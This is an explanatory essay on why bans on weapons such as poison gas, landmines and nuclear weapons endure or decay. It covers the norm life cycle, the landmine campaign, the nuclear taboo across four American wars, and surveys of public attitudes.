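# Why Weapons Norms and Prohibitions Endure or Decay: Theories from International Relations

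## What is a weapons norm, and how can we tell whether it is holding?

States have agreed, by treaty or long custom, not to use or own certain weapons, including poison gas, biological agents, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and lasers built to blind. Most states have also given up the right to build nuclear weapons. Some restraints on weapons have lasted much better than others. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against one another in battle. A 1936 rule required submarines to bring a merchant crew to safety before sinking its ship, but it collapsed within months of the outbreak of the same war. Scholars of international relations have offered several competing explanations for the difference. Governments now face proposals to restrain autonomous weapons and the most capable AI systems, and what we should expect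 from those proposals depends a good deal on which explanation is right.

### Norms, taboos, treaties and conventions

Most later work on the subject starts from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which reports general agreement that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". For weapons, the actors are states and their armed forces. "Appropriate" means that the community shares a moral judgement about the conduct, so its members disapprove when they see someone break the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink borrow a formula from the political scientist James Fearon: good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B and C. Under the norm against anti-personnel mines, for example, a responsible army does not lay mines that will go on maiming farmers and children after the war. A norm need not seem good to outsiders,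 and powerful norms once supported racial superiority and imperialism. Norms also vary in strength, and one may hold in a single region without holding worldwide.

A taboo is a prohibition backed by revulsion, so breaking it seems unthinkable and not just disadvantageous. The usual example is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, though scholars dispute how much of that record is due to revulsion.

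A mere convention carries no moral obligation. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) describe conventions as resting on a general recognition that everyone gains from doing the same thing, as when all drivers keep to one side of the road. NATO's common rifle cartridge is such a convention. It lets allies share ammunition, and a member that chose another calibre would have supply problems but would not face moral condemnation.

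Simmons (2009), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, defines a treaty as a formal agreement between sovereign states, usually in writing. A treaty can prohibit a weapon even when there is very little norm against using it. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, several leading military powers declined to sign, and aerial bombing soon became ordinary practice. Jurkovich, in *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?*, similarly questions whether norms really govern all the human rights that states have written into law. A norm can also affect states that never signed the treaty, as the case of the United States and landmines will show.

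### Bans on use, possession and development

Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating "slavery" or "sovereignty" as a single norm, because each is a bundle of rules that has changed over time. The same caution applies to "the ban on chemical weapons". A state can promise not to use a weapon, not to own it, or not to develop it, and these promises fail in different ways.

A government that violates a ban on using a weapon does so in wartime, usually in front of witnesses. It already has the weapon in storage, so it can go from compliance to breach in a day. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, forbids the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves its parties free to make and store both. Many governments joined with a reservation that they could reply in kind if attacked.

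States tend to break bans on possession in peacetime and in secret. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. A state can also leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a device three years later. But a state that has really given up its stocks must rebuild them before it can use them, which gives others time to react. Possession bans often require states to act as well as abstain. A state may have to declare what it holds, destroy it and admit inspectors. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disagreement about what a norm requires when it obliges states to act than when it obliges them to refrain.

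Weapons development is hard to identify because the evidence is ambiguous. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can grow the same organisms, so the Biological Weapons Convention forbids agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a state has broken the rule therefore depends on its purpose, which outsiders have to guess. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar gap, because a state may lawfully enrich uranium for reactors and end up close to having bomb material.

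The table lists the main agreements in order, with the years in which states concluded them and in which they took effect.

| Agreement | Concluded | In force | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declarations | 1899 | 1900 | Use of projectiles whose sole purpose is to spread asphyxiating gas; use of expanding bullets; for five years, dropping explosives from balloons |
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | 1928 | Use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war |
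| London submarine protocol | 1936 | 1936 | Sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew are safe, unless it refuses to stop or resists |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1970 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by any party except the five recognised nuclear powers, which undertake to negotiate on disarmament |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1975 | Development, production and possession of biological weapons |
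| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 | Development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, with inspections |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | 1995 | 1998 | Use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | 1997 | 1999 | Development, production, possession, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | 2010 | Development, production, possession, transfer and use of cluster munitions |

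Over the century, the agreements moved from restricting the use of weapons towards restricting their possession and development, though unevenly. For example, the protocol on blinding lasers, often cited as a ban that came before the weapon had spread, does not forbid states to develop or keep such lasers.

### Why compliance is a poor measure

The obvious way to tell whether a prohibition is holding is to count how often states keep it. The count misleads in both directions.

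States may comply with a norm because they never wanted the weapon. A landlocked country's record of torpedoing no merchant ships is not evidence that the submarine rule works. The problem is worse with treaties, because states choose which treaties to write and which to join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply well with international agreements, but argue that this is often because governments draft treaties that tend to ask for little more than the parties would have done anyway. Blinding lasers are a plausible case. Their near-absence from wars since 1995 could equally be due to a strong norm or to few armies having thought the weapon worth the trouble.

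A breach does not show that a norm has failed. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give the example of the ban on torture. If the United States breaks the ban but defends its conduct as a permitted exception, or if other states condemn what it did, the ban may end up stronger, because everyone involved has treated it as binding. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) go further in *Why norms rarely die*, arguing that norms can survive even high levels of non-compliance.

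It is also circular to infer that a norm is strong because states obey it and then use its strength to explain why they obey. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore separate the existence and strength of a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and look for evidence in what governments say. Because a norm contains a shared judgement about what ought to happen, a state that departs from it feels a need to justify itself, which leaves a record that scholars can study. Their example is the United States, which refused to join the landmine treaty and insisted on keeping its mines in South Korea. American officials explained at length why Korea was a special case, which Finnemore and Sikkink argue they would not have needed to do if there had been no norm against mines.

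The test is a good one, with two weaknesses. The first is that a government can give insincere explanations and go on doing as it likes. The second follows from Finnemore and Sikkink's account of internalization, the stage at which a norm is so widely accepted that nobody debates it. Governments offer no justifications when a norm is fully internalized, because no one thinks of breaking it, but they also offer none when no norm exists. Silence from a defence ministry could mean either. The test works best on norms that are established enough that a violator would be embarrassed, but new enough that governments still argue about them.

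Deitelhoff and Zimmermann conclude that judging whether a norm is holding requires looking at both what states do and what they say. They distinguish a norm's validity, meaning that the states it addresses accept it as a legitimate obligation, from whether states observe it in practice. They put validity first because they think a norm draws its force mainly from shared acceptance and only secondarily from enforcement. But observance affects validity, since states that see a rule broken constantly will stop trusting one another to honour it. They consider a norm stable while states still call violations violations and compliance stays fairly high, and eroding when breaches become widespread and nobody describes them as breaches any more. The level of compliance needed varies from norm to norm, and they give no figure. Scholars now generally use the term "robustness" to cover both how far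 states still accept a norm as valid and how far it still guides their actions when someone challenges it.

The use of chemical weapons in Syria shows that a government can violate a norm while still acknowledging it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. International investigators later attributed further chlorine and sarin attacks to its air force, which the government in Damascus denied. Yet the government never claimed a right to use gas, and by denying the attacks, however dishonestly, it conceded that such conduct would be wrong.

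Researchers have tried to make these judgements more systematic. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, assessed norms by how clear and specific they are, how long they have survived challenges, and how widely states agree on them, rather than by whether states obey them. Simmons and Jo, in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, combine evidence of beliefs, public statements and actions from governments, rebel groups, non-governmental organizations and ordinary citizens. Lesch and Zimmermann, in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), find that assessments of robustness still vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions, depending on whether a scholar gives most weight to legal form, compliance or breadth of agreement.

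Whichever measure one uses, some cases are much better evidence than others of whether a norm is holding. We learn something about restraint when a state has the weapon available and a military reason to use it but holds back, or when a state breaks the rule and then lies about it. We learn very little from states that kept a promise they were never tempted to break, and they make up most of the compliance record of any weapons treaty.

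### Two reasons to comply, and the theories built on them

Even when a state has clearly held back from using a weapon, its reasons may be unclear. Political scientists distinguish two kinds of reason. Under the "logic of consequences", a government compares its options by their likely results, knowing that other governments are doing the same. A general considering gas would ask whether it would break the enemy's line, whether the enemy would retaliate with gas, and whether allies would withdraw their help. Under the "logic of appropriateness", decision-makers ask what kind of state they represent, what kind of situation they face, and what such a state does in that situation, so a general may never consider gas as an option.

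If states observe a prohibition because they calculate that it serves their interests, they should abandon it when it no longer does, for instance when the enemy has no gas to fire back, whereas states that consider the weapon inappropriate should refrain from using it even when a breach would benefit them and go unpunished.

In practice the two logics are hard to separate. A government that complies because it fears condemnation is calculating, but it would have no condemnation to fear unless others sincerely held the norm. Both logics may also shape a single decision, as when a government rules out some options as improper and then calculates which of the rest is best. Or one may give way to the other over time, as when states first follow a rule out of prudence and later follow it out of habit, without examining it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue for a version of this last view, in which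 different logics dominate at different stages of a norm's life, and they reject the idea that norms and rationality are opposed.

Three of the main theories rest on calculation:

- Fear of retaliation: states refrain from using a weapon when the enemy could answer in kind, so the variable is the enemy's ability to do so.
- Verification: a prohibition lasts when the parties can check on one another, so the variable is the chance of catching a cheat in time to respond.
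- The number of capable actors: a prohibition becomes harder to keep as more states, companies or groups become able to build the weapon, so the variable is how many could.

The theory of moral stigma belongs to the logic of appropriateness. It holds that leaders refrain from using a weapon because it has come to seem illegitimate in itself, and that their restraint depends on the depth of that revulsion. The theory of military culture fits neither logic neatly. It holds that an armed service keeps a prohibition when the weapon has no place in the kind of war the service believes in fighting. Restraint then depends on how the weapon fits the service's settled beliefs, which can encourage use as easily as restraint.

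Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of the norm life cycle begins earlier than the other theories, before a prohibition exists. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new norm. The norm then spreads quickly among the remaining states and may eventually be taken for granted. The variable in this theory is how many states have adopted the norm, and which ones.

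## How do weapons prohibitions arise and spread?

The three stages of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle are emergence, cascade and internalization. They based the model mainly on the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war, and their most recent example was the ban on anti-personnel mines. Different people advance the norm at each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

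### Emergence

A new norm starts with people who want it badly, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also helped bring about the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Campaigners like Dunant often gain nothing for themselves, so Finnemore and Sikkink explain their efforts by empathy, altruism and belief in the idea. These campaigners still calculate carefully, but their aim is to change what other people want.

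Their main tool is persuasion. Much of it is what scholars call framing, which means choosing language that makes people see a familiar practice as a problem. An existing norm usually supports the practice. Commanders in Dunant's day regarded captured doctors and medical stores as spoils of war, and he had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning.

Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from. They may build one or use an existing body such as the United Nations, whose other work will then affect what they can promote. Non-governmental organizations can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they look for governments willing to take up the cause. Finnemore and Sikkink think that in most cases states must also write the norm into specific international rules before it can spread widely, because written rules define what counts as a violation and how others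 should respond.

### The tipping point and the cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm reaches its tipping point when enough governments have adopted it. The best numbers come from women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but afterwards countries acted without any domestic pressure.

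Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose that a norm rarely tips into a cascade of adoptions before a third of states have adopted it. In 1930, a third was about twenty states. They add that some states matter more than others, and call a state critical if its absence would compromise the norm's purpose. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. Britain and France were critical to the mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the ban influenced other African governments.

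During the cascade, governments that have adopted the norm press others to adopt it, with help from campaigners and international organizations. They praise and censure, offer or withhold material benefits, and monitor what others do. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization. A government may adopt the norm because it wants legitimacy, since its own citizens judge it partly by what foreigners say about it. It may also want to show that it belongs among its peers, or its leaders may want to think well of themselves. By this time, enough states have adopted the norm to change what people expect of a normal state, or at least of a normal European or liberal one.

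### Internalization

Finnemore and Sikkink cite the immunity of medical personnel in war as an example of a fully internalized norm. They attribute much of internalization to professional training, because professions teach their members to value some things above others, and those members go on to staff ministries and international organizations. Habit may account for the rest. For example, an army might internalize a mine ban by dropping minelaying from its manuals and staff courses until few of its officers know how to plan a minefield.

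### How campaigners made the landmine illegitimate

When six non-governmental organizations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, nearly every army treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price described four techniques campaigners used to make governments embarrassed to own the mines.

Campaigners against landmines made them a public issue by publishing casualty figures and photographs of amputees, many of them farmers and children hurt long after the fighting had stopped. They built a network that reached sympathetic officials inside governments. They also tied the new norm to older ones, which Price calls grafting. The laws of war already required armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a mine explodes no matter who steps on it, so campaigners could argue that existing law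 implied a ban. Finally, they demanded that governments justify their mines in public. Defence ministries had never needed to do this before, and the demand moved the burden of proof onto those who wanted to keep the weapon.

Finnemore and Sikkink think that what a norm prohibits also affects whether it spreads. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people seem to spread easily between cultures, especially when the causal chain leading to the injury is short. The two scholars suggest this may be why the temperance movement never reached a tipping point, although many of its organizers had also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. The explanation is loose, because artillery shells also maim civilians through a very short causal chain, and no campaign has come close to banning artillery.

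Governments first took up the question in a review of an existing United Nations convention on conventional weapons, in 1995 and 1996. Decisions there required consensus, so the military powers could block a ban, and they did. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately and to come to Ottawa to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. *Authority in the Breach* describes the calculation behind this. Negotiators preferred a strict ban with gaps in its membership to a weaker agreement with wider support, and they allowed no exceptions for particular places or periods. (Campaigners against autonomous weapons now face much the same choice.)

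By May 1997 about 60 states supported the mine ban. Britain and France joined them in the middle of the year, and negotiators in Oslo agreed on the text on 18 September. The United States, which had earlier backed the idea of a ban, did not get the exception it wanted for Korea and stayed out. *Networking for the Ban* attributes the American failure to the structure of the campaign. A few actors were hubs in the network and had disproportionate influence over its agenda, so the military powers could not win support for an alternative that kept mines legitimate.

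Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the landmine treaty in December 1997, but those states only signed it, and the number is slightly off. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ottawa Landmines Convention* (1997), drawing on the Canadian government's website, lists 123 signatories at the end of the conference on 4 December. The Cambodian Mine Action Centre's *Anti-Personnel Landmines* gives 122. Ratification, which makes a treaty binding on a state, often came much later. According to the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register, Algeria signed on 3 December 1997 and ratified in October 2001, while Angola signed a day later and ratified in July 2002. The treaty needed only forty ratifications to take effect, but did not do so until March 1999.

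A rapid cascade still occurred, but it consisted mostly of signatures. Signing at a well-publicized ceremony earns a government immediate esteem and requires little in return.

### Can anyone tell in advance when a norm will tip?

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and no criteria for predicting where or when it will. The one-third figure describes a pattern in past cases, and the mine ban supports it less than it seems to. The sixty states that supported the ban by May 1997 were about a third of the total, but any count that climbs from a handful to more than 120 has to pass through a third. To show that something changed at that point, we would need evidence that governments joined for different reasons before and after it, as researchers found for suffrage. Support for the mine ban grew too fast for that comparison. Domestic politics also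 still mattered at the supposed tipping point, since Britain announced its change of policy that same month, within weeks of electing a Labour government.

Entry into force came too late to mark critical mass for the mine ban treaty, although Finnemore and Sikkink suggest it in a footnote as a rough marker for treaties. The ban needed forty ratifications to enter into force, and the fortieth came in September 1998, nine months after the rush to sign.

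Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, disputes the mechanism as well as the timing. She argues from the bans on landmines and cluster munitions that both cascades began earlier than the life cycle model allows. In her account, governments moved early because they wanted to lead and campaigners praised them for it, while imitation of peers and the shaming of laggards mattered much less. She also argues that these norms took off partly because the great powers opposed them. A treaty without the United States, Russia or China leaves room for a country such as Canada to lead. If Petrova is right, a determined group of states and campaigners can engineer a cascade, and there may be no natural threshold.

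### The people on the other side

The life cycle model largely leaves out the opponents of norm entrepreneurs. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that scholars have focused so much on the promoters of new norms that their choice of cases has become biased. This matters for the one-third hypothesis because researchers who mostly study successful campaigns will not find out how many norms won over a third of states and then stopped spreading.

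Bloomfield calls defenders of the status quo "norm antipreneurs" and argues that they have significant advantages wherever the existing norm is entrenched. In the review of 1995 and 1996, for example, the consensus rule let opponents of a mine ban block it simply by withholding agreement. They lost that advantage when Canada moved the talks elsewhere. Bloomfield also describes roles between defending the status quo and campaigning to change it, including the "creative resister". The United States seems to have played this role in 1997, when it accepted much of the case for a ban but sought to keep some of its mines.

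Whaling, one of Bloomfield's cases, shows how a campaign can stall after an apparent victory. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by a large majority for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Bloomfield suggests that the anti-whaling states had more diplomatic and economic power, since the whaling states, apart from Japan, were fairly small. Yet Norway, which had lodged a formal objection, resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. Jennifer Bailey, in *Arrested Development* (2008), classed the campaign as a failed attempt at norm change, since it had not persuaded the states that most needed to change their minds.

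The moratorium is still in force, however, largely because lifting it would take three-quarters of the commission's votes. The campaigners of the 1970s now have the advantage of defending the status quo. A rule can therefore last for procedural reasons, whether or not anyone has internalized it, though this one has not stopped Norway and Japan from hunting whales.

Weapons treaties give their defenders less protection of this kind. Leaving the Ottawa treaty requires no vote, and a state at peace can withdraw on six months' notice. Poland did so between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Verdragenbank.

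### Adoption and survival

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle explains how a norm gains adherents much better than how it keeps them. Internalization should explain why adherents stay, but the term mostly describes a norm that has already lasted. Professional training and habit are real mechanisms that researchers could study, for example by checking whether an army still teaches minelaying. But Finnemore and Sikkink do not say how long such habits take to form or how well they hold up in wartime.

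Finnemore and Sikkink also do not discuss what happens when states begin to abandon a norm they have adopted, though they accept that many norms never reach a tipping point and that an established norm may later face competition from a new one. Their theory could naturally be extended to cover abandonment, but the 1998 article does not do this. Departures might also cascade after reaching a threshold of their own, and the exit of a critical state might do more damage than that of a less important one.

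The motives that the norm life cycle model gives for states joining during a cascade suggest that their support may not last. A state that joined to please its peers has reason to stay only while its peers care. If it comes to fear invasion, its allies may well forgive it for leaving, and if several neighbours leave together, the wish to conform becomes a reason to leave too. The norm entrepreneurs' own convictions should last longer, but most governments that sign during a cascade are not entrepreneurs. Many of them also gave up nothing they wanted, a problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified in treaty compliance generally.

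### Bans that the main producers never joined

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have all stayed outside the Ottawa treaty. Under the norm life cycle model, the number of adherents implies that pressure on these states should grow and that they should drift towards compliance. But the model's emphasis on critical states implies that the purpose of the ban remains in danger as long as the main producers can make and lay mines.

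There is fair evidence that objectors to the landmine ban have drifted toward it. Bloomfield notes that they came largely to conform with the norm, especially by not selling mines. Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, likewise finds that the treaty changed behaviour among non-members, including the United States, and concludes that powerful states cannot simply ignore a norm they have rejected. His later book is more qualified. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of it, some non-members have partly adapted to the ban and support complete prohibition at some point in the future, while others promote alternative legal rules that would let them keep using mines.

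States outside the treaty mostly moved toward its rules when doing so required little sacrifice. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia laid anti-personnel mines there on a very large scale, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine. These critical states had kept the option open and used it when they saw a strong military reason. The treaty therefore probably affects them most in their exports and peacetime policy, and least in a major war.

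The number of states that accept a prohibition matters even less when only a few states can make the weapon. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 and has more than seventy parties, over a third of the world's states, but no nuclear-armed state has joined or shown any sign of joining.

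## Does moral stigma restrain states by itself?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though several nuclear-armed states have fought enemies that had none. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, while each had thousands of warheads. One well-known explanation is the moral stigma attached to nuclear weapons.

### How stigma is supposed to work

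The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has done the most to develop this explanation. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she defines the nuclear taboo as a belief that states must not use nuclear weapons first. She calls the taboo a "bright line", meaning that people expect that even one small nuclear explosion in war would put them in a different and much more dangerous world.

In the simplest case, stigma restrains leaders through its political consequences. A president who feels no revulsion at a weapon may still expect allies to desert him and voters to punish him because they do. Stigma has a deeper effect when officials share it. They then leave the weapon out when they list their options, so nobody works out what it could do and the army does not train to use it. Officials may also come to believe that civilized states do not use such weapons, and that their own country would no longer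 be one if it did.

Tannenwald judges how strong the nuclear taboo is by asking who has to justify their position. In 1945 the few officials who had doubts about using the bomb had to make the case against it, but by 1991 people who publicly proposed using it risked being taken for cranks.

### How gas acquired its stigma

The history of poison gas suggests that a weapon's physical effects do not determine whether people stigmatize it. Goddard and Larkin note in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) that after the First World War, defenders of gas argued that it had killed fewer people than high explosives. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price asked why gas nevertheless became the forbidden weapon.

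Price found much of the answer in older attitudes and in accidents of timing. Europeans had long despised poison as a weapon of stealth that let the weak kill the strong, and gas inherited that reputation. The Hague declaration of 1899 prohibited gas shells before armies had come to depend on them, so governments gave up little by agreeing. But the declaration made gas suspect before it reached the battlefield in 1915. When Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, it could argue that the declaration covered only projectiles, whereas a new howitzer would have needed no such argument. After the war, diplomats increasingly treated abstaining from gas as something expected of civilized nations.

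Price's history is persuasive about how gas came to seem different from other weapons, but it is weaker evidence that stigma alone restrained armies. The European armies that refrained from using gas in the Second World War all faced enemies who could have retaliated with it, while Japan used gas against Chinese troops who could not.

### Japan and Korea

Nuclear weapons allow a better test of whether stigma alone restrains states. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, examined four wars in which the United States could have used them with little or no fear of nuclear retaliation, so simple deterrence gives no strong reason for its restraint. Other self-interested motives are harder to rule out, including fear of a wider war, a shortage of bombs and doubts about their military value. Tannenwald reasoned that if only such motives mattered, officials would have discussed nothing else.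 She searched government records and memoirs for "taboo talk", meaning remarks that a prohibition existed or that using the bomb would simply be wrong.

Deterrence theory predicts that the United States would use the bomb against Japan in 1945, and it did. Most leaders who knew about the weapon had assumed they would use it once it was ready, and Tannenwald calls the choice almost a non-decision. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. American bombers had already burned down large parts of Japan's cities.

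A theory based on stigma also predicts that the United States would use the bomb in 1945, since nobody had yet stigmatized it, so this case is not evidence for one theory over the other. It is still a useful baseline. The leaders of 1945 knew how powerful the bomb was and were mostly untroubled by it, which suggests that the later revulsion was not an automatic response to its power.

By the Korean War, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb but could barely threaten the United States with it, so deterrence theory predicts mild caution at most. China's entry into the war in November 1950 threatened the American-led forces with disaster, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff still advised against using atomic weapons, largely for military reasons. They had too few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe and saw few good targets in Korea. They also feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb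 less frightening elsewhere.

State Department officials worried instead about world opinion. One warned that month that it would react far more strongly to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same results. When President Truman left the impression at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Truman also seems to have felt horror at the weapon. According to Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, the air force chief reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy a dam on the Yalu River, and Truman refused to use one.

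Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. His National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. A shortage of bombs no longer prevented their use, since the stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187. On 31 March Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. At the same meeting, Dulles admitted that the United States could not use one given the state of world opinion, an admission the government kept secret until 1996.

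These minutes are the best evidence for the taboo in any of the four cases, because Eisenhower and Dulles disliked the constraint, were speaking in private and had no reason to invent it. They do not prove that the constraint would have held. In May 1953 the council approved a plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks failed. American forces would first drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts with mustard gas, then hit them with tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Carrying out the plan would have meant ignoring the stigma on both weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so we don't know whether Eisenhower would have gone ahead. The record supports little more than Tannenwald's conclusion that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and gave time for other things to happen.

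### Vietnam and the Gulf

North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union had them and China tested its first in 1964, so a broad version of deterrence predicts some restraint. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part. Officials worried more that an invasion of the North, or a nuclear strike on it, would bring the Chinese army into the war. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk was smaller than civilian officials did, and argued in 1964 that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive.

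Johnson's officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven military measures to speed up the war. The memo's author called the last one, laying waste to part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops were besieging the Marines at Khe Sanh, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak.

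Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, recalled describing some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners in 1965. One would use a nuclear explosion above the battlefield to drive metal projectiles at the enemy, so that the target suffered only conventional effects. The planners all objected, even when he proposed setting off the explosion inside the United States. Concern for people near the target cannot explain this, though worry about setting a precedent might. Cohen was a frustrated advocate writing years later, but his story is one of the few pieces of evidence that distinguish the taboo against nuclear weapons from objections to the damage they do.

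In 1969 President Nixon's advisers drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that possibly included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald infers that he did not share the taboo but gave way to people who did. This inference is weaker than the one from Eisenhower's minutes because it relies heavily on conflicting memoirs. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis. The protesters were also marching against the war as a whole and knew nothing of a secret nuclear plan.

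Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so deterrence again does not explain American restraint. In her later book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald points out that a small weapon used on Iraqi troops in the desert would have been militarily useful and would have killed few civilians. Yet when the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said they should not even think about them. The White House chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that".

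The coalition could win without nuclear weapons, which may be why it did not use them. Tannenwald accepts that it did not need them, but answers that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because nuclear weapons had long been stigmatized. She may be right, but armies improve their conventional weapons for many reasons, and it is hard to think of evidence that would refute her. President Bush's decision in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons, even if Iraq attacked with gas, is better evidence that stigma restrained the United States. His officials went on hinting in public that the United States might use them.

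The Gulf War also showed that stigma on one weapon can make others look acceptable by comparison. The nuclear taboo limited which weapons the coalition used much more than how much destruction it caused. The coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion. It also destroyed electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians later died from disease and lack of clean water, food and medical care. Officials generally explained that they could do equivalent damage without the moral stigma of using nuclear weapons.

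### A taboo or a tradition?

T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), accepts that leaders have treated nuclear weapons as different from other weapons but doubts that revulsion is the main reason. He calls non-use a tradition, a shared habit that leaders keep up because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. A leader who follows a tradition can still imagine breaking it and judge that an emergency justifies it.

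Scholars disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Goddard and Larkin cite Harald Müller, who holds that a taboo permits none. They contrast him with Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, who compare the nuclear taboo to the taboo on killing, which most people suspend in self-defence.

The four cases partly support Paul. Concern about reputation appears throughout the Korean War records, but Tannenwald found very little concern about precedent before the early 1960s, when governments began to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Precedent fits the later cases better. Powell told the defence secretary that they were not going to let the genie loose, a remark as much about what using nuclear weapons would lead to as about right and wrong.

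Reputation does not fully replace stigma as an explanation, however. Eisenhower's advisers feared for America's standing because they thought foreigners found the bomb abhorrent. Paul's account best describes leaders, most of whom may be prudent rather than revolted, but it still depends on some people finding the bomb abhorrent.

Paul has also studied wars in which a state without nuclear weapons attacked one that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, widely believed to have the bomb, in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982. The attackers evidently did not expect a nuclear response. A shared understanding about non-use would explain their confidence, though they may also have thought the stakes were too small for their enemy to use nuclear weapons.

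### What the surveys found

If revulsion holds leaders back, either because they feel it themselves or because they fear voters who do, ordinary citizens ought to feel it too. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of a story and compare their answers.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda and varied how likely nuclear and conventional weapons were to succeed. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and willingness to use them rose sharply when nuclear weapons were more likely to destroy the target. Most people who still objected feared setting a precedent that other states might later follow against the United States or its allies, a concern closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

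In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then posed a choice like the one Truman faced. According to Stanford News (2017), they surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015, using an invented news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, with the loss of 20,000 American lives, or bomb Iranian civilians to end the war. According to Washington Monthly, one group of respondents read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a second about a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, and a third about a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

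In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that about 60 percent of respondents supported the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people, and almost 60 percent approved of the one that would kill 2 million. In ordinary polls, approval of the 1945 bombings had fallen from 85 percent just after the war to 45 percent by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. But people answering those polls did not have to choose between foreign civilians and American soldiers.

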